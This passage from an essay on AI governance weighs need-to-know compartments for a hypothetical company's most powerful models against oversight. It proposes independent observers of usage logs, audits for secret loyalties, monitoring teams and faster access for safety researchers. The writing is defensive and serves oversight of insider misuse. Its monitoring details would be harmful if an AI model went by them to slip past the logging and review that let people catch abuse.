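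Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to oversee developers more closely, adopt principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Only the recommendation to share systems conflicts with the need-to-know principle. Letting the independent groups query the systems without giving them the weights would reduce the conflict but not end it.

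Much of the remaining conflict disappears if Calder separates using a model from watching its use. Six people could have access while ten others, from departments that answer to different executives, saw who had used it, how much and for what purpose. If each observer had a 20 per cent chance of noticing and reporting an abuse, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is

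1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%,

compared with 49 per cent for three observers. Ten observers who all worked for the same executive would be worth far less, because one order could silence them all.

Observers who see only summaries could still miss abuses that depend on the content of the answers, such as a plan for manipulating the board. At least a few would need to read the full log, which seems worthwhile even though it makes the compartment slightly larger.

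Stix and colleagues propose a permanent team to monitor internal use and a permanent board to supervise decisions about it. They would also have companies write a description of each highly advanced system's abilities and safeguards before internal use begins, and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Anthropic's promise to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees is a partial version of this. A chief executive would find it difficult to keep a model's abilities secret from the rest of the company if 200 people had read about them.

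### What safety researchers lose

Tight compartments also make it harder to test and study models. People who look for faults in a model often need the versions that a company most wants to restrict, such as the helpful-only one, and people who study a model's internal workings need access to more than its answers.

Delays alone can waste a lot of research time. Suppose Calder has 40 safety researchers who each make ten access requests a year, and each request takes three working days to approve. If researchers lose half of that waiting time, Calder loses 600 working days a year, or nearly three people's work. Some of the loss would be hard to see, because researchers would choose questions they could study without permission.

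Defenders of compartments can reply that safety researchers usually have a good claim to access under a need-to-know rule, so a rule that excludes them is badly designed. Better tools can also help. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give its researchers user-friendly tools that would not expose the weights directly. An interpretability team could use such tools to examine a model's internal signals if someone had built the measurement it needed.

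These replies work well for planned research but less well for accidental discoveries. The 9/11 Commission's objection applies to those, because approvers cannot tell in advance who will recognise a model's strange behaviour. Sharing written findings with more people than have access to the model would solve part of this problem.

Calder could give its safety researchers standing access to the versions they use most, with full logging, and promise to decide any other access request within one working day. The researchers should also be able to appeal decisions to someone outside the team that built the model, because that team may have its own reasons to avoid scrutiny.
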